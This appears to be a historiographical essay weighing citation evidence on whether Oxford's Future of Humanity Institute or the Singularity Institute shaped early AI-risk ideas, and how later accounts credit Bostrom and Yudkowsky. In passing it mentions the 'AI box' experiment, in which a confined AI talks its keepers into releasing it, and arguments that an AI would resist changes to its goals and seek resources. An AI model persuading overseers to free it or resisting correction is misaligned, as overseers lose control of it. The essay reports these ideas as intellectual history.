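To exclude these posts, we need to know who worked at FHI on the day each was published. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom and Sandberg separately from the research associates, but it gives no dates and leaves out Armstrong. Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" is numbered as a 2010 FHI report, so he had some connection with the institute before it employed him. The procedure should treat his posts from before his employment as an outsider's under the staff rule, but flag them so that a reader can also see the total without them.

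The next table shows how much the totals change.

| Set of posts | All | Without FHI staff | Without any FHI affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 on Overcoming Bias | 48 | 45 | 21 |
| Tagged FHI on LessWrong, to 2014 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Tagged posts plus the five untagged examples | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The only tagged post by a member of staff before 2015 is Dewey's "The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money". The third row's total falls to 11 if someone at FHI also wrote the list of technical reports, as the list's instructions for citing them suggest. None of these removals affects the two posts that use Oxford material in an argument.

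The tagged set almost certainly understates Armstrong's effect, because it has nothing by him before 2015. He wrote two of the five tagged posts from 2015 to 2017, one about vacancies at FHI and one about its work with Google DeepMind. His research posts, which matter more here, aren't in the set. Only a search by author would show how many of LessWrong's references to Bostrom came from him.

Removing posts according to who wrote them is also imprecise. It removes Dewey's appeal for money but keeps "Could you be Prof Nick Bostrom's sidekick?", a 2014 post by Robert Wiblin that served FHI in much the same way. The account that posted the *Superintelligence* visualisation has been deleted, so we can't tell whether the rule should apply to it.

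The removed posts may still be evidence of influence. If Armstrong explained an FHI argument on LessWrong and other users adopted it, Oxford influenced the forum more directly than it could have through a journal. The total without staff posts measures only how often people outside FHI chose to cite its work. Both totals are worth reporting, and the one without staff posts should include outsiders' comments on Armstrong's posts, since they show how his readers responded to the ideas.

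## Testing direction and timing

In June 2001 Yudkowsky cited a draft of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* in *Creating Friendly AI*. When Bostrom published the paper in March 2002, he cited *Friendly AI 0.9*, an earlier version of Yudkowsky's document. Anyone who counted only the Singularity Institute's references would miss the second citation and might conclude that ideas travelled only from Bostrom to Yudkowsky.

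Counting references in only one direction doesn't show who influenced whom. The five references to Oxford staff in the 2010 summary could fit any of three explanations: the Singularity Institute learned from Oxford, Oxford learned even more from the Singularity Institute, or both took their main ideas from people such as Good, Vinge and Omohundro. To tell these apart, we need to count Oxford's references to the Singularity Institute, find out how much each side had published that the other could cite, and trace particular ideas by date.

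### How often Oxford cited the Singularity Institute

*Existential Risks* is one of two papers from before FHI that can serve as a baseline. The other, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), discusses what goals people should give a superintelligent machine. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which Bostrom wrote at FHI, examines what can be predicted about such a machine whatever its goals are. The table counts works that the Singularity Institute issued or its staff wrote.

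| Paper | References | To the Singularity Institute | Share | To Bostrom or FHI | Singularity Institute people thanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks* (2002) | 104 | 1 | 1% | 15 | 1 of 19 |
| *Ethical Issues* (2003) | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | No thanks given |
| *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | 22 | 4 | 18% | 4 | 1 of 9 |

The 1% in the first row is low mainly because the paper covers so many other topics, including asteroids, engineered viruses and drivers' overconfidence. In the paragraph on badly programmed superintelligence, Bostrom cites eight works, one of them by Yudkowsky. He imagines a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked it to. He refers readers to *Friendly AI 0.9* for further analysis and cites it again in the appendix.

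The 2003 paper depends more heavily on Yudkowsky. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might still persuade its keepers to let it out. His evidence is Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him. Bostrom's main recommendation is that a superintelligence should have friendliness as its top goal, and his note on "friendliness" refers to *Creating Friendly AI*. This is about the strongest evidence of influence a reference list can provide, and it is comparable to Yudkowsky's use of "existential risk" two years earlier.

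In one of the four 2012 references, Bostrom quotes a long passage from Yudkowsky's AI chapter about old magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women in torn dresses. The artists had apparently assumed that an alien would share human tastes, and Bostrom uses the example to warn against making the same assumption about machines. The other three references are brief and concern the problem of giving an AI the right values, an agent's reasons for changing its goals, and how it might restate those goals when its understanding of the world changes.

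Adding Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, which he wrote as an associate of the Singularity Institute, would raise the count from four to five (23%). Counting only work by paid staff might lower it to three (14%), because Peter de Blanc, who wrote one of the four, may not have been on the institute's payroll, although his manuscript has its name on it.

The 2010 summary is the closest match in the other direction. If we leave out each side's citations of itself, five of the summary's 22 remaining references are to Oxford staff (23%), and four of the 18 in *The Superintelligent Will* are to the Singularity Institute (22%). The percentages are this close partly by chance, since one more reference would move either by about five percentage points, and a single paper by Bostrom can't represent everything FHI wrote about AI between 2010 and 2013. Still, these two documents don't support the idea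 that influence ran mainly one way.

Under the institute rule, the counts favour the Singularity Institute over FHI. The summary has only two references to work done at FHI (8% of its full list), while all four of Bostrom's references are to work done at the Singularity Institute or issued by it. This is mostly because the rule favours the older organisation. The Singularity Institute was founded five years before FHI, so nearly all of Yudkowsky's cited work counts as institute work, whereas Bostrom's best-known papers came out before FHI existed.

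The two sides also read each other's drafts and thanked each other in their acknowledgements. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's founders, in 2002 and Muehlhauser, its director, in 2012. Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom in the AI chapter.

A citation share for *Superintelligence* would be harder to interpret than one for these papers. The Singularity Institute's staff commented at length on drafts of the book, and Bostrom did not have to cite their suggestions. The text draws on Yudkowsky in at least one place. Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that a village idiot and Einstein are closer in intelligence than Einstein and a superintelligence. But none of the twelve works in the review's reference list is by Yudkowsky, so a count of its references would not include him.

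Both men also left out references that a reader might expect. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that people who were unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence how they would have judged it after very long thought, with better memory and intelligence. A year later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* made a similar idea the AI's goal, whereas Bostrom had offered it as a way to settle hard questions. Philosophers had long appealed to idealised judges of this kind, so Yudkowsky could have reached his proposal without Bostrom.

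On nanotechnology, Yudkowsky may have influenced Bostrom rather than the reverse. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence should be developed before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom doesn't cite Yudkowsky for this argument, but the version of *Creating Friendly AI* he had read may not have included it.

### How much there was to cite

*AI risk bibliography (draft)*, which the Singularity Institute compiled in 2012, shows how little the Institute's writers could have cited from FHI. It lists works that discuss at length either the likelihood of the danger or possible solutions. The FHI column in the next table includes all of Bostrom's works on the list but leaves out two that Armstrong wrote before FHI hired him.

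| Date of work | All entries | Bostrom or FHI staff | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2005 | 31 | 4 | 2 |
| 2006–2010 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| 2011 to early 2012 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Forthcoming | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 7 | 16 |

(Bostrom and Yudkowsky's joint chapter is in both columns of the "forthcoming" row.)

Bostrom has four entries from before FHI opened, from 1997, 2002, 2003 and 2004. After that, the FHI column is empty until the forthcoming papers. According to the Singularity Institute, FHI's salaried staff published nothing substantial on AI risk in FHI's first six years. A count of zero for FHI in those years is therefore almost no evidence of what the Singularity Institute's writers thought of Oxford.

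The compilers missed some work by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its archive has three technical reports on machine intelligence from before 2012: the brain emulation roadmap of 2008, Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" of 2010 and a survey of opinion in 2011. "Utility Indifference" proposes a safety method, so it clearly belonged on the list. The other two are borderline. Even with the two reports from 2006–2010 added, FHI would have only two of the 32 works in that period (6%), against the Singularity Institute's eight (25%).

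The bibliography also provides a fairer test of citing habits than raw shares do. It lists four early Bostrom works, of which Yudkowsky's 2006 AI chapter cites one and the 2010 summary cites three. It also lists 13 Singularity Institute works that had come out by the end of 2011, and Bostrom cites three of them in *The Superintelligent Will*. A paper with 22 references could hardly cite all 13. But the Singularity Institute does seem to have made good use of the little that Bostrom had written on the subject, which total counts would hide.

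A bibliography compiled in 2012 is imperfect evidence of what people knew in 2006, because it lists what seemed relevant later to compilers who knew their colleagues' manuscripts best. Nine of the 16 Singularity Institute entries were published by the institute itself or posted by a staff member on his own website.

By contrast, *References*, an outside reading list on the website of a group preparing the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, dates mostly from 2010, with later edits. Of its 66 different works, five (8%) are by Bostrom, one of them with Sandberg, and two (3%) are by people at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon. Counting Michael Anissimov, who also worked with the institute, would add a third.

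The two lists rank the organisations in opposite orders, partly because they cover different subjects. The outside group wanted material on the Singularity in general, so its list included Alvin Toffler's books on social change and videos of walking robots. Two of its five Bostrom entries are about transhumanism. Only one of the five, the roadmap, was a finished work from FHI, and another was an unpublished manuscript called "Intelligence Explosion". Academics may also have noticed a philosopher with journal articles more readily than a charity that published on its own website.

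### Existential risk and the size of the lost future

The spread of "existential risk" is the easiest to date. According to Bostrom's acknowledgements, he presented an early version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001. He posted his draft to the Extropians a month later, and Yudkowsky quoted his definition a month after that. The first statement, the first adoption and the first explicit reference fall within about ten weeks, and the influence runs from Bostrom to the Singularity Institute.

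Publication dates alone would give the wrong order. Bostrom's article is dated March 2002 in Oxford's archive, nine months after Yudkowsky quoted it. Yudkowsky's acknowledgement establishes the correct order. Without it, a historian might have credited Yudkowsky with the term.

The argument about the size of the lost future is harder to trace. According to this argument, extinction would be so bad mainly because of all the people who would then never live. If ten trillion people could live in the future, an action that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any ordinary charity could save. Bostrom gave the argument in detail, with estimates of the number of lives, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

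Bostrom had already outlined the argument in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that counting future generations multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a factor that depends on how much we discount future benefits. He therefore proposed a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The central idea predates both institutes. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also end human history.

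We know of one occasion when Bostrom put the argument directly to the Singularity Institute's audience, at its Singularity Summit in 2006. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted a transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). In it, he repeats his definition of existential risk and says that reducing such risks by even the tiniest amount is "arguably more valuable than anything else you could do", at least from a utilitarian point of view. He then suggests several things worth considering, including Friendly AI research.

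Yudkowsky ended his draft chapter on biases that year with the same concern, but none of the four Singularity Institute papers counted earlier cites *Astronomical Waste*, so no citation shows that he took the idea from Bostrom. Bostrom probably did influence him, since the two had been exchanging ideas for eight years. But Yudkowsky had already described the stakes as the future of humanity in 2001, and Parfit's book was available to both men.

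The same talk contains a possible case of influence in the other direction. In IEET's transcript, Bostrom describes an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He uses it to explain why people neglect very large dangers. Yudkowsky's draft has a section on the same bias, and Bostrom was editing the book the draft was written for. Either could have pointed the bias out to the other, or both could have found it in the psychological literature.

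### The two theses of 2012

Bostrom named two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be brilliant and care only about counting grains of sand, even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would accept. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

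According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals would be useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent that wants to achieve something in the future generally has a reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals and acquire resources. *The Superintelligent Will* adds in a note that even a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources, because it could always use extra resources to check its count.

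Read together, the theses undercut the hope that a very intelligent machine would be harmless by default. They have different histories.

Bostrom was already defending something like orthogonality when he argued with Yudkowsky in December 1998, and Yudkowsky came to hold a similar view between 2000 and 2003. In 2003 Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. The dates so far fit Bostrom influencing Yudkowsky better than the reverse.

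Explicit references suggest the opposite direction, from Yudkowsky to Bostrom. In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a chapter with a fuller warning against expecting machines to think like people, and Bostrom quoted it in 2012 before stating the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's next contribution came after the thesis had been named. The reading list in Pablo's EA Forum entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, gives Bostrom's paper and then a blog post by Yudkowsky from 5 May 2013. Depending on where we start, the idea travelled from Bostrom to Yudkowsky, from Yudkowsky to Bostrom, or, as seems most likely, back and forth several times.

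Instrumental convergence came to FHI from outside. Bostrom credits Omohundro with two "pioneering" papers and writes that their underlying idea is the same as his own. He disliked Omohundro's phrase "basic AI drives" because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps them with most of their other aims. Bostrom also worked out when an agent might have reason to change its own goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise.

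Omohundro worked for neither institute, but people at the Singularity Institute encountered his argument before those at FHI did. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* dates one of the two papers to the Singularity Summit of September 2007, where he presented it. By 2010 Shulman had written a paper for the Singularity Institute on what Omohundro's drives implied for catastrophic risks, and the institute's summary relied on Omohundro for its main argument. In 2012 Bostrom cited both Shulman's paper and Omohundro's. This is the best example of an idea that reached FHI after people in California had developed it, though Bostrom had already seen the danger himself by 1999, when he hinted that a superintelligence might care about its supply of atoms.

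| Idea | First dated statement | Use by the other side | First reference between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom, April 2001 | Yudkowsky, June 2001 | Yudkowsky cites Bostrom, June 2001 |
| Size of the lost future | Bostrom, 2002 in outline and 2003 in detail | Yudkowsky, 2006 | None in the four papers |
| Orthogonality | Bostrom, December 1998 | Yudkowsky, between 2000 and 2003 | Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky, 2012 |
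| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, September 2007 | Shulman, 2010, then Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom cites Shulman, 2012 |

"First" here means first among the documents examined, and an earlier version of an argument made by email or in a conference talk could easily turn up. Bostrom soon received credit for the theses after he named them. The Singularity Institute listed his paper as forthcoming in the spring of 2012, and *Three new papers on AI risk* gave LessWrong's readers his definitions of both theses. A Singularity Institute writer who cited Bostrom for instrumental convergence in 2013 would have added to the count of Oxford citations, even though the institute was already using the idea before his paper.

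### Drafts, delays and private conversations

Yudkowsky's two chapters were published in 2008, and the surviving drafts are dated August 2006. But Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, quotes a 4 June message in which Yudkowsky posted both to the Extropians' list. The list's readers could therefore read them two years before the book appeared.

Hanson's reply also shows how early some objections were circulating. He called the chapter on biases excellent but didn't see why a single isolated AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. He argued that people and species improve mostly by sharing what they learn, so the AI would need to be enormously better at sharing knowledge within itself than with others. He made this case at length in his public debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, more than two years after the reply.

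Joint work could take even longer. The draft of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by Bostrom and Yudkowsky gives 2011 as its expected publication year. The Singularity Institute listed it for 2012 and later for 2013, and a catalogue dates the chapter to 2014. Four of the eight peer-reviewed publications that *Three new papers on AI risk* first listed for 2012 slipped to 2013. Printed dates aren't always reliable either. The chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) has a 2012 copyright date but gives the authors' employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that the Singularity Institute adopted only at the end of January 2013.

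Publication delays can also make work from one institution look like work from another. Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in the appendix to *Existential Risks*, when he was at Yale, but his article on singletons came out in 2006 and so counts as FHI work. One of his examples in the appendix was a friendly superintelligence, for which he cited *Friendly AI 0.9*. When Yudkowsky argued from the concept in 2008, he was using an idea that Bostrom had partly illustrated with Yudkowsky's own work. *Existential Risks* also lists *The Future of Human Evolution* as a 2001 working paper, so Bostrom must have written some version of it at Yale, although the chapter published in 2004 looks like Oxford work.

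Writers sometimes cited work that wasn't yet public. In a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) used Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for a machine that carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. He cited a forthcoming work by Bostrom, presumably the draft of *Superintelligence*, which came out two years later. Muehlhauser traced the idea itself to a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots ordered to guard humans from harm interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist.

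The best remedy is to date each work by both its publication and the earliest version that anyone outside could have read, and to infer a direction only when both dates give the same order. Instrumental convergence passes this test. Omohundro presented his paper in 2007 and published it in 2008, and Bostrom's draft book wasn't circulating at FHI until January 2011. "Existential risk" fails the test, and we can infer its direction only because Yudkowsky explicitly credited Bostrom.

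Private conversations can't be corrected for in this way. Bostrom thanked Atkins for comments on *Existential Risks* but didn't say when he received them. If Atkins read a draft before April 2001, Yudkowsky could have known Bostrom's argument while he was still writing *Friendly AI 0.9*, and Bostrom's earliest influence on the Singularity Institute would be greater than the reference suggests. If Atkins read it later, Bostrom may have learned about Yudkowsky's design from him.

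## Do founder-centred histories undercount Oxford?

In September 2025 a New York Times reporter wrote that Yudkowsky had "more or less invented" the field of AI safety. The profile, originally titled *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* according to Currier (2025), also appeared in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. The reporter mentions Bostrom once, as the philosopher who popularised a thought experiment about paperclips, and never mentions FHI.

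We say writers undercount Oxford if they give it less credit than the evidence supports under every reasonable counting rule. Leaving out Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk gives Oxford too little credit under the staff rule, which covers everything FHI's salaried researchers ever wrote, but not under the institute rule, which starts in November 2005. That omission therefore wouldn't prove an undercount. Leaving out *The Superintelligent Will* could prove one, because Bostrom wrote it at FHI in 2012 and it counts as Oxford work under all four rules.

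The test is easy to pass for the early years. In the Singularity Institute's papers, the institute count is zero until 2010 and then only two, so a history of the field's origins can hardly give FHI too little credit. The test is much harder to pass for 2012 to 2014, when Bostrom named two of the field's central theses and published *Superintelligence*. Applying it also requires some judgement about length, since nobody expects a publisher's three-line biography to list every contributor.

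### Eight accounts compared

Three of the accounts in the table below centre on Yudkowsky or his organisation: the Times profile, the short history in the Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan, and the author biography on Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in that 2025 book that the world must stop building superhuman AI.

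Three more come from FHI or from Tom Ough, a writer who interviewed its staff. One is Sandberg's final report. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, written for the magazine Asterisk, recounts the institute's rise and closure, and his *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) devotes a chapter to Bostrom.

The remaining two are academic papers. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents on the worst dangers facing humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied co-authorship.

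The table covers only what each account contains about the field's origins and early years.

| Account | Names FHI | Names Bostrom | Main credit to either | Earliest date for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2011 | Yes | No | None | None | None |
| Times profile (DT Next) | No | Yes | Popularising the paperclip example | None | Interviews with Yudkowsky |
| Penguin, hardback page | No | No | None | None | None |
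| Sandberg | Yes | Yes | Overcoming Bias, conferences, *Superintelligence* | 2006 | Archived web pages, publications, memory |
| Ough, essay | Yes | Yes | The concept of existential risk | 2001 | Interviews, Sandberg's report |
| Ough, book | Yes | Yes | Bringing superintelligent AI into academic study | 2001 | Interviews, Sandberg's report |
| Jehn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The term "existential risk" | 2002 | Bostrom's paper, citation data |
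| Roytburg and Miller | No | Yes | Originating AI safety, with Yudkowsky | None | Published works |

### Accounts centred on Yudkowsky

The Times reporter explains Yudkowsky's fears through "orthogonality", "instrumental convergence" and an "intelligence explosion", and introduces each as Yudkowsky's name for an idea.

Yudkowsky uses all three terms but coined none of them. Bostrom named the first two in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012, and the third goes back to Good in 1965. Someone new to the subject would assume that all three were Yudkowsky's. The profile fails the test for the first two terms, because that paper counts as Oxford work whichever rule we choose.

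Founder-centred histories leave out contributors' names more than their ideas. Crediting only Bostrom would still omit Omohundro, whose argument underlies instrumental convergence.

The profile's account of orthogonality leaves out part of the history as well as the name. The reporter presents orthogonality as one reason Yudkowsky, after moving to the Bay Area in 2005, came to think that friendly AI would be very hard to build. But Yudkowsky had accepted the basic point by 2003, and Bostrom had been pressing it on him since 1998. The reporter describes the Extropians as a group of futurists whom the young Yudkowsky met online, but doesn't mention that Bostrom was one of them. No counting rule covers emails, so this omission doesn't fail the test as defined. It still seems a more serious gap than the missing credit for a name.

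The profile also credits Bostrom only with popularising the paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity to get raw materials for paperclips. It adds Yudkowsky's claim that the example rests on a misunderstanding of one of Yudkowsky's ideas. He may be right, as the two had been exchanging ideas for years. But the reporter gives no date or document for the original idea, while Bostrom published his version in 2003. A dated paper is better evidence than a recollection more than twenty years later. Giving Bostrom full credit would not change the institute count, because the 2003 paper predates FHI.

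Earlier in the profile, the reporter describes Yudkowsky as "among the first to warn" about powerful AI, which is accurate and doesn't deny anyone else credit. Only the stronger claim that he more or less invented the field is a problem.

Publishers' biographies vary in the same way. On its page for the hardback, Penguin calls Yudkowsky "the founder of the field of AI alignment research", meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On its page for the e-book edition, Penguin calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment", which leaves room for other founders.

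Most similar biographies make the weaker claim that Yudkowsky was one of several founders. MIRI uses the same phrase as the e-book page. Hachette, the American publisher, calls him "one of the founding researchers", and TIME describes him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Another MIRI biography makes no founding claim and mentions his chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI. Of six short biographies, one calls him the only founder, four call him one of several, and one doesn't say whether he was a founder. The six aren't independent, since the e-book page and one of MIRI's biographies also share a phrase about "influential work spanning more than twenty years". But even people with a reason to promote Yudkowsky usually don't call him the sole founder.

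The hardback wording probably doesn't undercount FHI either. FHI issued its first technical proposal for making AI safe, Armstrong's "Utility Indifference", in 2010, nine years after *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of AI came earlier, but it relied on Yudkowsky for the meaning of "friendliness". If the field is defined narrowly as technical work on making AI safe, Yudkowsky has a better claim than anyone at Oxford to have started it.

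Shapira, in the 2026 podcast episode *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, calls Yudkowsky "the man who laid the foundation for the AI safety movement". In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant recalls that one of Yudkowsky's achievements had astonished Metz, a journalist who was writing a book on the subject: in the early 2000s Yudkowsky had decided to build a community alert to the dangers of AI, and he had succeeded. Citation counts can't confirm or refute these accounts. FHI helped launch Overcoming Bias and lent its name to LessWrong, but Yudkowsky wrote much more of what people came to read.

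The Singularity Institute's account of its own history is harder to judge. In his letter opening the 2011 plan, Vassar, then the institute's president, claimed that the institute's research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced AI beneficial. The plan lists three Singularity Summit speakers, including Omohundro, who went on to do important work. Bostrom also spoke there, in 2006, but the plan doesn't name him.

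This looks like an undercount under the staff rule, but that is much less clear under the institute rule, because FHI had published so little on machine intelligence by then. The plan was partly an appeal to donors, so it is better evidence of how the Singularity Institute wanted to appear than of what its researchers had read.

### Accounts from the Oxford side

The subtitle of Ough's essay gives FHI too much credit by saying it "brought us the concept of existential risk". Bostrom was presenting the concept in April 2001, four years before FHI opened, and Ough writes that Bostrom was studying such risks "as early as 2001". An editor may have written the subtitle, but many readers will remember it better than the dates.

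Ough also implies that Bostrom had reached Oxford by 2001. In the book, Ough places him there by 2003, which fits the other records much better. Using the earlier date would mean counting *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom wrote at Yale, as an Oxford paper.

The essay gives Yudkowsky less credit. Ough describes an FHI workshop that brought together "hitherto disparate thinkers" such as Yudkowsky, who "went on to become" a prominent theorist of superintelligent AI. This is presumably the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, or a workshop held around it. Sandberg lists Yudkowsky among the conference speakers and AI as one of several topics. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for seven years and arguing with Bostrom for ten. By the same test applied in reverse, this passage undercounts the Singularity Institute under any rule.

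The chapter in Ough's book is more accurate. He writes that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom, and calls him one of the most influential thinkers of our time. He also claims that their joint authorship "symbolised the entrance" of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia, but those ideas had entered it earlier. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's two chapters on global risks in 2008, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed the one on AI in the third edition of their standard textbook. The joint chapter with Bostrom came out in 2014. Ough is right that Oxford helped to bring Yudkowsky into academic publishing, but Bostrom first did so as an editor rather than as a co-author.

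Sandberg is the most careful of the Oxford writers, and he admits that FHI was often not the only early actor. But to support his statement that FHI's members had discussed the danger for many years, he cites an old page on Bostrom's personal website. That may be good evidence about Bostrom, but it is weak evidence about FHI as a whole.

Bostrom wrote that FHI helped to incubate AI safety research, the existential risk and rationalist communities, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. By saying "helped", he acknowledges that others contributed, so his summary doesn't undercount anyone. He may overstate FHI's part in the rationalist community, since FHI's direct contributions to LessWrong were minimal. He also wrote that ideas born at FHI had spread widely. That is true of the names he gave to the two theses in 2012, but existential risk,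 the paperclip example and his argument about the size of the lost future are all older than FHI.

The Oxford accounts are not independent of one another. Ough interviewed Bostrom and Sandberg and quotes from Sandberg's report, and Bostrom hosts Ough's chapter on his website. Their agreement about FHI's importance is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be. The Times profile has a similar weakness, because the reporter relied mainly on several conversations with Yudkowsky.

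Both sides can also cite the same people. The Times reporter quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Ough quotes Altman calling *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company, to their first major investor in 2010. One of those founders, Demis Hassabis, gave a talk at FHI's conference in January 2011. Together, this evidence suggests that the founders of the companies now building AI were listening to both sides, though a historian could use either half of it to argue that one side mattered most to those companies.

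### Academic histories

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents whose reference lists overlapped, discarded irrelevant groups, and kept 1,105 documents for their review. They named Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the field's most impactful researchers, judging by citations and the catalogue's relevance score. Ord, a philosopher, also worked at FHI.

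The ranking is based on Bostrom's 2002 paper, Bostrom and Ćirković's edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The last two count as FHI work under the institute rule. Jehn and colleagues add that *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of the three. This is strong evidence against a history of existential risk research that leaves out Oxford.

It is much weaker evidence about who started the field of AI risk. Jehn and colleagues searched for documents that use Bostrom's own term and another that he and Ćirković made prominent. People who use those terms are likely to cite the works that introduced them, so the search favoured Bostrom. A search for "friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky coined, would presumably favour him.

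Jehn and colleagues found only about 10 documents a year around 2010, compared with more than 150 in 2023, so most of the citations behind the ranking must come from people who wrote after *Superintelligence*. Those citations are weak evidence of what anyone was reading in 2006. The catalogue also records authors' universities but not the institutes within them, so it can't separate FHI from the rest of Oxford.

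Jehn and colleagues state that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and cite his 2002 paper, but they give this as background, not as a result of this analysis. They are right that Bostrom introduced it, but the date is slightly late, since Yudkowsky had already quoted Bostrom's definition in June 2001.

They also leave out much of the Singularity Institute's role. They name FHI, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Cambridge centre as examples of research institutes that grew out of these ideas, but not the Singularity Institute, which is older than all four. Their summary of AI research mentions Yudkowsky once, as Bostrom's co-author on the ethics of digital minds. Newspaper profiles can undercount Bostrom, but a history based on citations can also undercount Yudkowsky, because much of his work on the dangers of AI came out on his institute's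 website or on blogs, which a catalogue of academic research covers poorly.

Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". This does not undercount Bostrom, and "like" allows for others. But this claim too is background, and their data, 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, are too late to show how the field began. The view they attribute to Yudkowsky, that any superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, is the argument of his 2025 book. They give no dates for either man's early work, so the quoted sentence is better evidence of the two men's reputations in 2025 than of who influenced whom.

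They studied joint authorship instead of citations, partly because they consider citations a noisy signal of how researchers receive one another's ideas. Measured by joint authorship, the two institutes would look very close in 2013, when their researchers wrote several papers together. This may be one reason later researchers name the two men together.

### The case for the founder-centred view

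The main argument for crediting Yudkowsky is that his work came first. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, before FHI existed. Both are about how to give a powerful AI the right goals, which is still the central problem of alignment research. FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. If founding a field means being the first to work full-time on its main problem and to set up an organisation for that purpose, Yudkowsky founded alignment research.

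His defenders can also point out that reference lists can miss influence in either direction. The two sides cited each other at similar rates in the papers that can be compared, and a reference list wouldn't show the Singularity Institute's help with drafts of *Superintelligence*. In a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Raffi Khatchadourian judged that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought. Many of those ideas came from the mailing lists and websites where Yudkowsky was writing.

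Another argument is that references are the wrong measure for someone like Yudkowsky. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction meant to teach reasoning. The Times reporter writes of routinely meeting employees of leading AI companies who say it inspired their choice of career. An engineer who joined the field because of the story is unlikely to cite it in a paper, whereas one who learned the same arguments from *Superintelligence* can cite an Oxford book. Counting citations therefore favours Oxford, and a historian who relied on them alone would probably give Yudkowsky too little credit. This seems the best argument for the founder-centred view, though it supports the claim that Yudkowsky recruited people more than the claim that he invented ideas.

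TIME dates Yudkowsky's work on alignment from 2001. That date fits *Creating Friendly AI* and is easier to defend as the start of his founding role than 2000, the year he founded the institute. In 2000 he wanted to build a superhuman AI himself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, told the Times reporter that he seemed to think nobody else on Earth was smart enough to do it.

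### The case against

Emails between Bostrom and Yudkowsky from December 1998 show that Bostrom saw part of the danger first, which complicates the founder-centred view. If founding a field means recognising its problem, Bostrom has the better claim of the two for that year. But recognising a problem in an email is a much smaller contribution than building an organisation around it, and Yudkowsky went on to write far more about possible solutions.

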